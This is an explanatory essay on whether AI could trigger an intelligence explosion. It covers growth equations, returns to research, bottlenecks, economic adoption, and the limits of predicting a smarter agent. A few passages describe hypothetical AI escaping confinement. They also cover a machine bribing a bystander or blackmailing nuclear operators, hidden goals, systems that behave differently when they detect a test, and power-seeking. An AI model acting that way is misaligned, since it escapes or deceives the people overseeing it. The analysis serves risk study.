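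No real machine can be infinitely able, so the equation must stop describing the world before it reaches infinity. If k is 2, the 29th doubling would take about half a second, and nobody could build or even test a new machine that quickly. Something the equation leaves out, such as the supply of chips or electricity, would have slowed progress by then. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century. A well-known model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite in 2026, but the United Nations has since projected that it will level off at about 11 billion.

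Such an equation can still be accurate for a while. If the one in the example above held for 9.9 years and then failed, machines would by then be a hundred times as able as at the start. The practical question is how far ability would rise before something stopped it.

### How long each generation takes

AI improves in steps, although the growth equation treats improvement as continuous. Researchers design a model, train it, test it and only then use it to help build the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the time each round takes the *generation time* and shows that it greatly changes the results.

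Ord first keeps the equation continuous but lets the speed of improvement depend on ability in any way, not only as a power such as I². Growth can then be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. One example is dI/dt = I × log I, which might apply if AI researchers each became slightly more productive as their number grew. Such cases are rare in a continuous model because the speed of improvement has to fall within a narrow range.

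They become the normal result once improvement happens in steps. Ord proves that ability can become infinite at a particular date only if it grows without limit over successive generations and the generations shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time.

| Generation time | Improvement in each round | Growth over time |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | The same amount | Linear |
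| Always the same | The same percentage | Exponential |
| Always the same | A rising percentage, without limit | Faster than exponential, never infinite |
| Halves every round | The same amount | Infinite at a fixed date |

The last row looks surprising because the improvements do not get bigger. Ord illustrates it with a scenario that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. After four years they have made infinitely many doublings, compared with two if each doubling had taken two years.

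Ability can remain finite at every date even if the time each round of improvement takes shrinks towards zero. If the rounds take one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, their total length grows without limit, so only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Ability at that date is then finite, however much each round adds.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get close to zero. Designing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but such improvements soon run out if the model stays the same. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that the longest training runs now last three months or more. At that pace there could be at most four generations a year.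 If each were twice as able as the last, ability would grow 16-fold a year, which is extremely fast but still only exponential.

In a scenario Ord finds plausible, machine ability first grows exponentially at a pace set by human researchers. As machines take over the research, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises. Once the generation time cannot fall further, growth remains exponential at the faster rate until the machines run out of room for improvement and their ability levels off.

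Whether growth is exponential can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, but each fixed gain in rating multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by the same amount, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. Changing the scale usually doesn't affect whether growth becomes infinite, but there are exceptions. When a program stops making mistakes at a task, its average time between mistakes becomes infinite, while its share of correct answers only reaches 100 per cent. The program may still be useless at every other task.

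Ord concludes that no measurement over a limited period can show whether growth is heading for infinity. If AI improved by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but that pattern could continue forever without growth becoming infinite. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times. He also warns against taking comfort from the mathematics, because even if AI made research only ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would happen every year.

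### Whether ideas become harder to find

Thorstad argues against the claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. Much of his case against it is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish caught are near the surface and easy to fool, while those that remain live deeper and are more cautious.

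Research has become less productive in several fields. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because companies spent vastly more on research. By 2014, each unit of research achieved an eighteenth of what it had in 1971. Thorstad adds that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so AIs doing research would face it too.

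The main counterargument is that, even if all this is true, the supply of researchers would grow too. Chan and colleagues, a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers if AI matched human experts and cost no more to run than today's models. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, but even the low end is far more than the thousands of researchers AI companies now employ. Each improvement in efficiency would also let the same computers do more research, so the outcome depends on whether this extra work would outweigh the growing difficulty.

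Economists measure this balance with the *returns to research effort*, r, which is how many times efficiency doubles when the total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers the same computers can run. An r above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers leads to more than double the number in the next round, so progress accelerates, while an r below 1 means that progress slows. An r above 1 corresponds to a k above 1 in the growth equation.

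Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research, with central estimates ranging from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues averaged the underlying figures and found that each doubling of efficiency would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would by then be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

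These estimates are very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the plausible range for r extends below 1, and a separate estimate for computer chess is 0.83. The historical data also come from years when companies were rapidly buying more computers, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from the extra computing power, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

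Ord adds that models of this kind mostly describe machines doing more research with the same computers rather than becoming more intelligent. He calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as a minimum, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors cleverer.

In another argument about diminishing returns, Thorstad cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power had produced only linear improvement in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil. Ord's point about scales is a good reply for chess and Go, whose ratings are logarithms of the odds of winning. It is less helpful for weather, because people want forecasts that reach more days ahead, and measuring progress on a different scale doesn't extend the forecast.

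### Tasks that hold up the rest

Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can slow the entire process. By Amdahl's law, if machines cannot speed up a tenth of the work, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast.

A research team can sometimes work around a bottleneck, however. If nobody is free to check results by hand, the team might run more automatic tests. Let h be the share of research tasks that only people can do, and σ (sigma) how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, where 0 means not at all. Even with unlimited machines for all the other tasks, the most research that a fixed number of people could support, compared with what they could do alone, is:

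limit = (1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

If people are still necessary for a tenth of the tasks and σ is 0, the limit is 10 times, as in Thorstad's example. If σ is 0.5, it is 100 times. The formula comes from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which uses a central value of 0.61 for σ, giving a limit of about 370 times. The limit also rises whenever machines learn to do another task, so a bottleneck stops an explosion only if the share of tasks that need people shrinks too slowly.

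Tadepalli concludes that an explosion driven by software alone needs two kinds of progress at once. *Capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, has to rise quickly enough that the tasks left to people do not hold up the rest. *Efficiency*, the amount of research that AI does with a given amount of computing power, also has to rise quickly enough. If only capability rose, a fixed number of computers would be spread over more and more tasks.

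Tadepalli estimated capability from the length of task that AI systems can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length has doubled roughly every 131 days since 2023. On Tadepalli's central assumptions, each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. Better software accounts for only part of the trend, but that part alone is more than three times as fast as an explosion would need. Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of researchers at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold, so returns are only slightly above 1.

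Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values, and both kinds of progress were fast enough in 49 per cent of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to give a precise one. A more reliable finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. Better measurements of efficiency would reduce the uncertainty more than better measurements of everything else combined.

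The model leaves out another possible bottleneck, the computing power needed for experiments. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if researchers have to test ideas on ever-larger models as AI advances, though it might if they can learn enough from small tests. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. In some tests, the best models already choose experiments more efficiently than human experts, so AI could also reduce the number needed.

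Thorstad's remaining objection concerns physical limits. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they use too much power, and new factories cost billions of dollars. These facts are strong evidence against endless improvement in hardware, but weaker evidence against a software explosion, which would use existing chips. Software must have limits too, but nobody knows how much room for improvement is left. Genewein and colleagues expect growth to flatten eventually into an S-shaped curve, but say it is unknown at what point this would happen because the automation of AI research has only just begun.

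The objections are reason enough not to be confident that machines will quickly become thousands of times more intelligent than people. But they do not rule out a shorter burst of acceleration, in which machines make ten years of progress in one or two before slowing down. Such a burst would be enough to cause very large changes.

### Whether AI research is accelerating yet

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or computers only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. The index combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

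The actual gain in productivity seems to be smaller than 15 per cent a point. Between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models improved by 16 points. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out at 9 per cent a point even assuming that Claude had not helped them before February 2025. A gain of 15 per cent a point would have made them about nine times as productive. The researchers think that even the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also think that the gain from each point is increasing, so past averages may understate the effect of the next model.

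Two of them add, in a research note from METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI systems, that they do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Much of what AI has done alone so far may have been the easy part. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the lower branches. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a test by METR based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made the training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent took people about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions.

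### From AI research to the economy

AI research could accelerate while the rest of the economy did not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve AI from the broad ones that raise economic output. AI systems learn fastest where a computer can check the answer immediately, as in programming and mathematics. Running a care home or negotiating with a supplier gives slower, less clear feedback, so progress there could be much slower.

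In growth models, the effect of adding machines depends on whether people are still needed to run them. A farm with one driver gains little from a second tractor, because nobody can drive it. If machines could do the driving, the repairs and all the other work, the farm could spend the income from each harvest on machines that made the next harvest bigger, without waiting for more people. If machines also produced the ideas for better machines, growth could accelerate. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones therefore emphasise full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

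Tasks that still need people can hold back the whole economy even when there are few of them. Suppose half of a hospital's budget pays for diagnosis and half for nursing. If AI made diagnosis free, the hospital could treat at most twice as many patients for the same money, and nursing would then take up the whole budget. Further improvements in diagnosis would not let it treat any more patients. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. As machines make some things cheap, people spend a larger share of their money on whatever machines cannot speed up.

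The strength of the effect depends on how easily computing and information can substitute for ordinary inputs such as labour. The economist William Nordhaus treated this as the central question in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). If they substitute easily, cheaper computing can make growth accelerate; otherwise, the ordinary inputs limit growth. Nordhaus tested economic data for signs of an approaching acceleration and concluded that one was not near. His data predate the AI systems of the past few years, so they are better evidence about earlier computers than about machines that could do most office work.

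More recent models include ways AI and the economy could speed each other up. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, better AI improves AI research directly. It also brings in revenue, which companies can spend on more computers and data to train the next models and on more computing power for research. Together, these effects could sustain an acceleration even if none could alone. For example, if their strengths were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, they would add up to 1.1, above the threshold of 1. The effects that depend on revenue are slower, because companies first have to sell products and build data centres.

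According to Chan and colleagues, economists led by Tom Davidson reached a similar result in 2026 for software and hardware research together. Davidson's group found that automating both fast enough could in principle cause explosive growth, even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could speed up technological progress even if it does not improve itself. The world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, because it takes decades to raise and train researchers. The amount of thinking AI does grows more than 500 times as fast. At first this makes little difference, because AI contributes so little. Once AI does about as much as all humans, the combined total grows at nearly AI's rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less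 than ten years. The argument assumes that more thinking leads to more technology, which is least likely where slow experiments or scarce materials hold up progress.

Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which more than half the participants thought technological progress was at least as likely as not to become over ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through purchasing, production and everyday use before they affect the economy.

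### Slow adoption or weak effects

AI companies have quickly changed how they work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff first wrote code themselves, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and by 2025 were using agents that could write whole files. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent.

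Most other companies report much smaller effects. *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), by the consultancy McKinsey, found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues cite another 2026 survey, in which nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

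Slow adoption is one explanation. An insurer may buy an AI system but still send every claim through the same four departments. The system could save a great deal once the insurer reorganises the work, but reorganising might take years.

The other explanation is that AI has only a weak effect on the business even when staff use it well. The insurer's AI might write letters in seconds, but customers would still wait three weeks for someone to inspect the damage. There are some signs of this in programming. An influential 2025 study found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower, and Chan and colleagues note that models that do well on benchmarks do not always make people more productive at work. However, models have improved a great deal since 2025.

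The 37 per cent figure fits both explanations. It counts companies that report any effect, so it could stay flat while the effect on those companies grew. Profits can also leave out benefits that go to customers. If every insurer cuts its costs by a tenth and competition makes them all cut their prices to match, customers gain but profits stay about the same. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate suggesting that chatbots are worth substantially more to their users than the revenue they bring in.

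Comparing similar companies that adopted AI at different times would help separate the two explanations. If adoption is the problem, companies' costs should keep falling for years after they start using AI, as they reorganise their work. If the effect is weak, early adopters should make a small gain and then stop improving. Such comparisons can mislead, because companies that adopt new technology early may be better run anyway.

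AI companies provide a cleaner test, because slow adoption can hardly explain weak results there. Anthropic reports that its engineers each produced about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If the efficiency of its models is not improving faster than before, writing code was probably not what limited progress. Outsiders cannot yet check this, because the leading companies publish too little about how much computing power they use to train their models. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to release these figures and to run randomised trials of how much more productive people become with a more capable model. A company could run such a trial by giving its newest model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams a few months before the rest.

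## Predicting an agent more intelligent than oneself

Vinge argued in 1993 that people could not know what more intelligent machines would do, which makes it harder to prepare for rapid change. He thought science-fiction writers had felt this problem first, because they tried to work out in detail what technology might bring. They had once placed superhuman minds millions of years in the future, but when they began to expect such minds soon, they met "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge had "only analogies" for what would happen a month or two after such minds appeared.

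Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. *Weak superhumanity* is a mind like a person's that runs much faster, while *strong superhumanity* is better in some deeper way. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of its own time, would ever reach a human insight. People could in principle follow a fast but human-like mind by taking longer over each step. They might never follow a strongly superhuman mind, and Vinge thought this kind was the better guide to the future.

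The usual argument for Vinge's limit is an analogy with chess, set out in Yudkowsky (2007). Anyone who could foresee every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could make those moves and so play as well as Deep Blue. Likewise, anyone who could foresee everything a superhuman mind would do would have to be at least as intelligent as that mind. Yudkowsky sorts ideas about the Singularity into three schools and attributes to Vinge's school the strong version of this view, in which the future after such minds is "absolutely unpredictable".

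The argument does not support so strong a conclusion. *Event horizon thesis*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, notes that being unable to predict everything does not rule out predicting something. Vinge himself made predictions about the time after machines surpass human intelligence. He expected progress to be much faster, and thought the machines would not be people's tools, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

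One of Vinge's other arguments even depends on predicting what a superhuman mind would do. To show that nobody could safely confine such a machine, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Ten years of planning for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the masters. Vinge predicted that the prisoner would find a way out, but did not say how.

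### Unknown moves, known results

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a page from an online reference work on AI safety, states that a less intelligent agent cannot predict a more intelligent agent's exact moves in a domain too complicated for perfect play. But as people become more confident in a chess program's strength, they can be surer that it will win, even as they become less sure of its next move. This combination is called *Vingean uncertainty*.

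The Elo formula forecasts the result of a chess game from the two players' ratings. A lead of 400 rating points gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 points raises it to 0.99. The formula uses no information about openings or tactics, so someone who has never played chess can make the forecast.

A weak chess player can also predict something about a much stronger player's moves. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky, who plays about two games of chess a year, guesses that the former world champion Garry Kasparov is more likely to open with the king's pawn than with the pawn in front of the king's knight, and that Kasparov will not allow an immediate checkmate. Yudkowsky is less sure that Kasparov will protect his queen, because giving it up might serve a purpose that a weak player cannot see.

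Yudkowsky then imagines writing down a probability for each move Kasparov might make in any position, and having a computer choose moves at random with those probabilities. In any position, he would assign the same probabilities to the computer's next move as to Kasparov's. Yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. When Kasparov makes a move that Yudkowsky thought unlikely, he has probably seen something Yudkowsky missed, whereas the computer has probably blundered.

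Yudkowsky can make the same forecast of each move for Kasparov and the computer, yet forecast opposite results, because he cannot work out where every possible move leads. He expects Kasparov to win because he knows that Kasparov is trying to win and is good at it. The computer has no such aim and would play even worse than Yudkowsky, who would choose the best move he could see every time.

People can get around the limit on predicting a program's moves by running the program. A reader commenting on Arbital's page points out that someone could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper. That would take far too long, but a second computer running the same program could do it quickly. The principle therefore limits what people can foresee by their own thinking, and developers can learn a great deal by running copies of an AI system on trial tasks. Trials are less informative if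 the system can tell that it is in one, or if the real situation is too large to reproduce.

A programmer whose chess program plays better than they do cannot foresee its moves unaided. A machine that designed a more intelligent successor would face the same limit, and would have to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor would do.

### What the prediction depends on

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. To predict this, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city.

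Predicting what a more intelligent agent will achieve requires a known goal, evidence of the agent's ability, and a situation in which ability decides the result. Chess provides all three, because the rules define winning, ratings record past results, and luck plays little part. Outside games, any of the three may be missing.

If the friend secretly wanted Yudkowsky to miss the flight, the turns would look just as unfamiliar, and he might not find out until too late. When an agent's goal is unknown, greater ability makes the result harder to predict. If we don't know where a tourist wants to go, we can expect one with a bus pass to be somewhere in the city this evening, but one with a private jet could be almost anywhere. Developers choose which behaviour to reward in an AI system, but many different goals could produce that behaviour. Rendall and colleagues therefore consider it uncertain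 whether a superintelligence's goals would conflict with people's.

Evidence of ability is easiest to get where the same task comes up repeatedly. Kasparov's moves and a lesser grandmaster's look equally good to Yudkowsky. His belief that Kasparov is better means that he thinks Kasparov is more likely to win, and enough games would show whether he was right. If a machine had designed a thousand sound bridges, people would have good reason to trust its next bridge, but little reason to expect that it could end a civil war.

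Ability does not always decide the result of a game. It makes no difference in a lottery, and a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a careful opponent. But these limits hold only if the players cannot act outside the game. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a hypothetical machine that turns some of its circuits into a radio, reaches the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The example is far-fetched, but real contests often do not limit players to a fixed set of moves. A company that cannot win a contract on price may sue its rival or lobby for a change in the law. This freedom can help the weaker side too, since people losing to a machine might be able to unplug it.

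A correct prediction of the result can leave out most of what people care about. A win for Kasparov could end in any of an enormous number of positions, and it hardly matters which. But a passenger who reaches the airport on time will still mind if the driver hit a cyclist on the way. Similarly, if a city asks a machine to end its traffic jams, someone could be confident that it will succeed without knowing whether it will retime the traffic lights or close half the roads.

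A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that a system doesn't have to be intelligent for its results to be easier to predict than its actions. Nobody can say exactly when a thermostat set to 20 degrees will turn the heating on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room, but anyone can predict that the room will stay at about 20 degrees. The reader is right that the steady pursuit of a goal is enough to make a result predictable. Intelligence lets an agent overcome more kinds of obstacles to its goal. If the boiler breaks, a thermostat can do nothing, but a caretaker can call a plumber and borrow heaters.

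### Surprise without superiority

Arbital calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* when people cannot think of everything it might do. An agent more intelligent than people will usually be uncontainable in a complicated domain such as the real world. An agent is *strongly* uncontainable when it also knows facts that people do not, so that they would not recognise its plan as a good one even if they saw it in advance.

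Arbital gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they would not know that a gas cools as it expands. They would still notice the cool air once the machine was running. People can often judge a result when they could not have judged the plan, but this is little help if the result is harmful and irreversible.

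A machine can also be unpredictable without being more capable than people. It may search among options that people rarely consider and still do worse overall than people would. Arbital suggests that most stories about AI programs doing surprising things can be seen this way. The video-game programs that collected points by going in circles surprised people, but they did not play the intended game well.

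Surprise alone is poor evidence that a machine is superior. Suppose a forecaster thinks a new chess program is equally likely to be 400 Elo points stronger or 400 points weaker than a certain player, and would make as many surprising moves in either case. A surprising move would then leave the odds even. A win against the player is much stronger evidence. Ignoring draws, the program would win about 91 per cent of games if it were stronger and 9 per cent if it were weaker. One win therefore raises the odds that it is stronger to about 10 to 1, and a second win to about 100 to 1.

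Outside chess, it can take much longer to find out whether a surprising idea has succeeded. A computer can check a strange mathematical proof line by line, but people may not be able to tell whether a strange business plan is brilliant or foolish until the company has made or lost money.

### Whether anyone can discuss what they cannot conceive

In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if, by hypothesis, they cannot yet conceive of it, and he doubts that it is worth trying. He calls the phrase "vastly exceeds human capabilities" "more of a placeholder than a definition". He thinks it is more productive to ask what a superintelligence could not do, or would struggle to do.

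Fearon illustrates the problem with a series of threats and responses in which, for every defence, someone can imagine an AI ability that defeats it. An AI might hack into a country's nuclear command system, so the country disconnects the command system from outside networks, but the AI might then brainwash or blackmail the people who run it. The AI might invent a perfect missile defence, so the country smuggles small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory instead, but the AI might detect all the smuggling.

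Fearon argues that if people may assume a superintelligent machine has any ability that physics allows, they can imagine endless threats and no protection against them. The only rational policy would then be to destroy research on such machines everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build one first would also make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers.

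Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, yet biological warfare has become a real risk. They are right, but the example shows only that some hard-to-imagine dangers turn out to be real, not how many do, so it gives no reason to think that any particular one is likely.

The reply also does not quite address Fearon's main argument, which is that advanced AI is unlikely to let one country escape the threat of another's nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues are mainly concerned that people could lose control of the machines. Fearon states that he has no considered view on the danger from artificial agents that act for themselves.

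Vingean uncertainty offers a partial answer to Fearon, because people can define a superior agent by its results without knowing its methods. A beginner at chess can define a stronger player as someone who usually wins, even if the beginner can't imagine how. Genewein and colleagues' threshold for superintelligence likewise specifies which groups of experts the system must outperform, without specifying how it would think.

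Fearon's complaint still applies to careless uses of this reasoning. Someone who insists that a machine "would find a way" can keep saying so no matter how many ways others rule out. The claim is reasonable about a chess champion facing a beginner, because there is plenty of evidence that champions beat beginners, but it is weaker about a machine defeating every possible nuclear defence, because there is no record of such contests and nobody knows whether winning is possible.

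### What people can still predict

Some predictions about a machine do not depend on knowing its goals or plans. For example, it will not send a signal faster than light, however intelligent it is. Fearon adds that a machine's opponents can make themselves unpredictable too. If a general chooses between several lines of attack by tossing coins in private, the machine cannot predict the choice. In principle it could calculate how the coins will land, but it lacks the detailed measurements this would require. It might still learn the plan once the general gives the order.

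Fearon also points to limits on collective decisions. Suppose a town can afford only one new building, and three residents rank the options as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Gym | Library | Pool |
| Ben | Library | Pool | Gym |
| Cat | Pool | Gym | Library |

Two of the three prefer the gym to the library, two prefer the library to the pool, and two prefer the pool to the gym. Whichever building the town chooses, a majority would prefer a different one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can always satisfy a short list of modest conditions, so a superintelligence could not find such a method.

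A machine also could not work out which health system is best by calculation alone, since the answer depends partly on who ought to benefit. It might still suggest a compromise nobody had thought of, or persuade Ben to change his mind.

Because of instrumental convergence, people may also be able to predict that a machine will seek money, computing power or influence without knowing its final goal. Rendall and colleagues add that governments competing for influence are likely to want AI that helps them gain power, and that governments that do not seek power may lose ground to those that do. It is therefore easier to predict that a machine or government will seek power than what it will do with that power.

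Average results are easier to predict than single ones. A player with a 400-point lead has about a one in eleven chance of losing any one game, again ignoring draws. Over 100 games, the player should win about 91, and will usually win between 85 and 97. A company that has used an AI system to answer 10,000 customers can estimate how well the system will answer the next 10,000, as long as the customers keep asking the same kinds of question.

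Predictions are least reliable for events that happen only once. Fearon contrasts running a national air traffic system with trying to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack. Air traffic provides new data every day, so people can see whether a machine is managing it well. The attack would require a huge number of things to go right the first time, and nobody could rehearse it realistically. A machine might forecast such an attack better than any general could, but Fearon warns that it would be very hard to tell whether its forecasts were better or badly misleading.

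## Forecasting when it is not known who is ahead

The sensible way to forecast the effects of AI depends on whether humans or machines are more capable, and in many areas nobody knows. On a smaller scale, a general who cannot tell whether a machine's forecast is better than the human staff's does not know which to act on.

### Three possible states

If humans are ahead of machines, past technologies are a reasonable guide. Cars, electricity and computers each took decades to spread, and engineers could take them apart and find and correct most of their faults. A forecaster can also ask experts to check a machine's plans, since the experts understand the subject better than the machine does.

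If machines are ahead, past technologies are a much less useful guide, because none of them could come up with better ideas than their users. Forecasters can then rely only on what they know about the machines' aims and about physical limits, such as how fast concrete sets. If they have good evidence about the aims, they may still be able to predict results without predicting the steps.

Humans and machines may also each be better at some things, so that neither is ahead overall. The consequences then depend on which abilities matter most. For example, machines might be better than people at designing houses but worse at building them. They would then greatly change a town that is short of houses because its architects are overworked, but hardly change one that is short of bricklayers.

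Forecasters who don't know whether humans or machines are ahead can't tell which of these methods to use. New evidence may not help, because they may have to judge who is ahead before they can interpret it. For example, a machine might advise a water company to drain the reservoir behind a dam that the company's engineers consider sound. The advice is probably a mistake if the engineers understand dams better than the machine does, but if the machine understands them better, it has probably found a crack that the engineers missed.

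### What an average forecast hides

In the invented example below, an economist forecasts how fast the world economy will grow each year. The spread is the standard deviation, so growth should fall within one spread of the central forecast about two-thirds of the time.

| State | Probability | Central forecast | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans ahead | 0.45 | 3% | 1 point |
| Machines ahead | 0.20 | 50% | 15 points |
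| Each ahead at something | 0.35 | 10% | 4 points |

The average forecast is 0.45 × 3 + 0.20 × 50 + 0.35 × 10, or about 14.9 per cent, which does not describe any of the three states. If growth within each state follows a bell curve, growth has only about a one in ten chance of being within three points of the average. The median, which growth is equally likely to be above or below, is about 5.8 per cent, and that is not typical of any state either. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that when AI progress may be exponential or faster, uncertainty expands so quickly that the mean or median forecast may be of little use for making decisions.

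The problem gets worse over longer periods. After ten years, the economy would be 1.3 times its present size with humans ahead, 2.6 times in the mixed state and 58 times with machines ahead. At the average growth rate, it would be four times as large as now. A power company that built enough plants for the average would probably end up with far too many or far too few.

The economist could try to improve the forecast for each state, or try to find out which state is the real one. To compare the two, one can split the variance, a measure of how widely the results are scattered, into two parts:

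variance = Σ p(m − M)² + Σ ps²

- p is the probability of a state, and Σ means adding up the results for all three.
- m is the central forecast for that state, and M is the average forecast, 14.85.
- s is the spread within that state.

Not knowing the state contributes 318.5, or about 86 per cent of the total, and the spreads contribute the other 51.1. Perfect forecasts for every state would remove only the remaining 14 per cent, and halving all three spreads would remove about 10 per cent.

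Even an unreliable test of who is ahead would be more useful than that. Suppose machines would pass the test 90 per cent of the time if they were ahead, 60 per cent of the time in the mixed state and 10 per cent of the time if humans were ahead. On average, the result would reduce the variance by a quarter. But if the machines passed, the economist would become less certain about growth, and the variance would rise from 370 to about 517. This is because the probability that machines are ahead would rise from 20 to 41 per cent, making very fast growth a serious possibility but still not likely.

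Knowing who is ahead is more valuable the more the states differ. If growth with machines ahead were 12 per cent instead of 50, and nothing else changed, not knowing the state would account for only 23 per cent of the variance. Someone who thinks that slow adoption and slow experiments would limit growth even with very capable machines therefore has less reason to care who is ahead, at least when forecasting growth.

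### Why it is hard to find out

Tests of AI do not show which system is best once the systems can do nearly everything on them. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR could not use the results to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, partly because its progress seemed in line with earlier trends.

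METR's best-known measure tries to avoid this problem by using human working time as a common scale. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's *time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes 50% of the time. Researchers can then compare models that took different tests, but someone still has to build the tests and time people on them. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains that people could not forecast benchmark scores for the AIs of 2027 because nobody had yet built tests hard enough for those systems.

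Longer tests are expensive because skilled people have to be timed on each task. The tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Timing three people on each of 50 month-long tasks would require more than 12 years of skilled work, and the best models might have changed several times before the results were ready. The scale also cannot rate a task that no person could finish in any amount of time, although such tasks would be the clearest evidence that machines were ahead.

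People may also struggle to grade work that is better than their own. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume that those in charge have roughly similar minds to the people they govern. A parliament can hand control of interest rates to a central bank because its members can watch what the bank does, judge the results and take the power back. Rost discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory that people can accept an authority whose reasoning they don't understand, as long as they can judge its record, but warns that they might be unable to judge even the record of an authority far more capable than they are.

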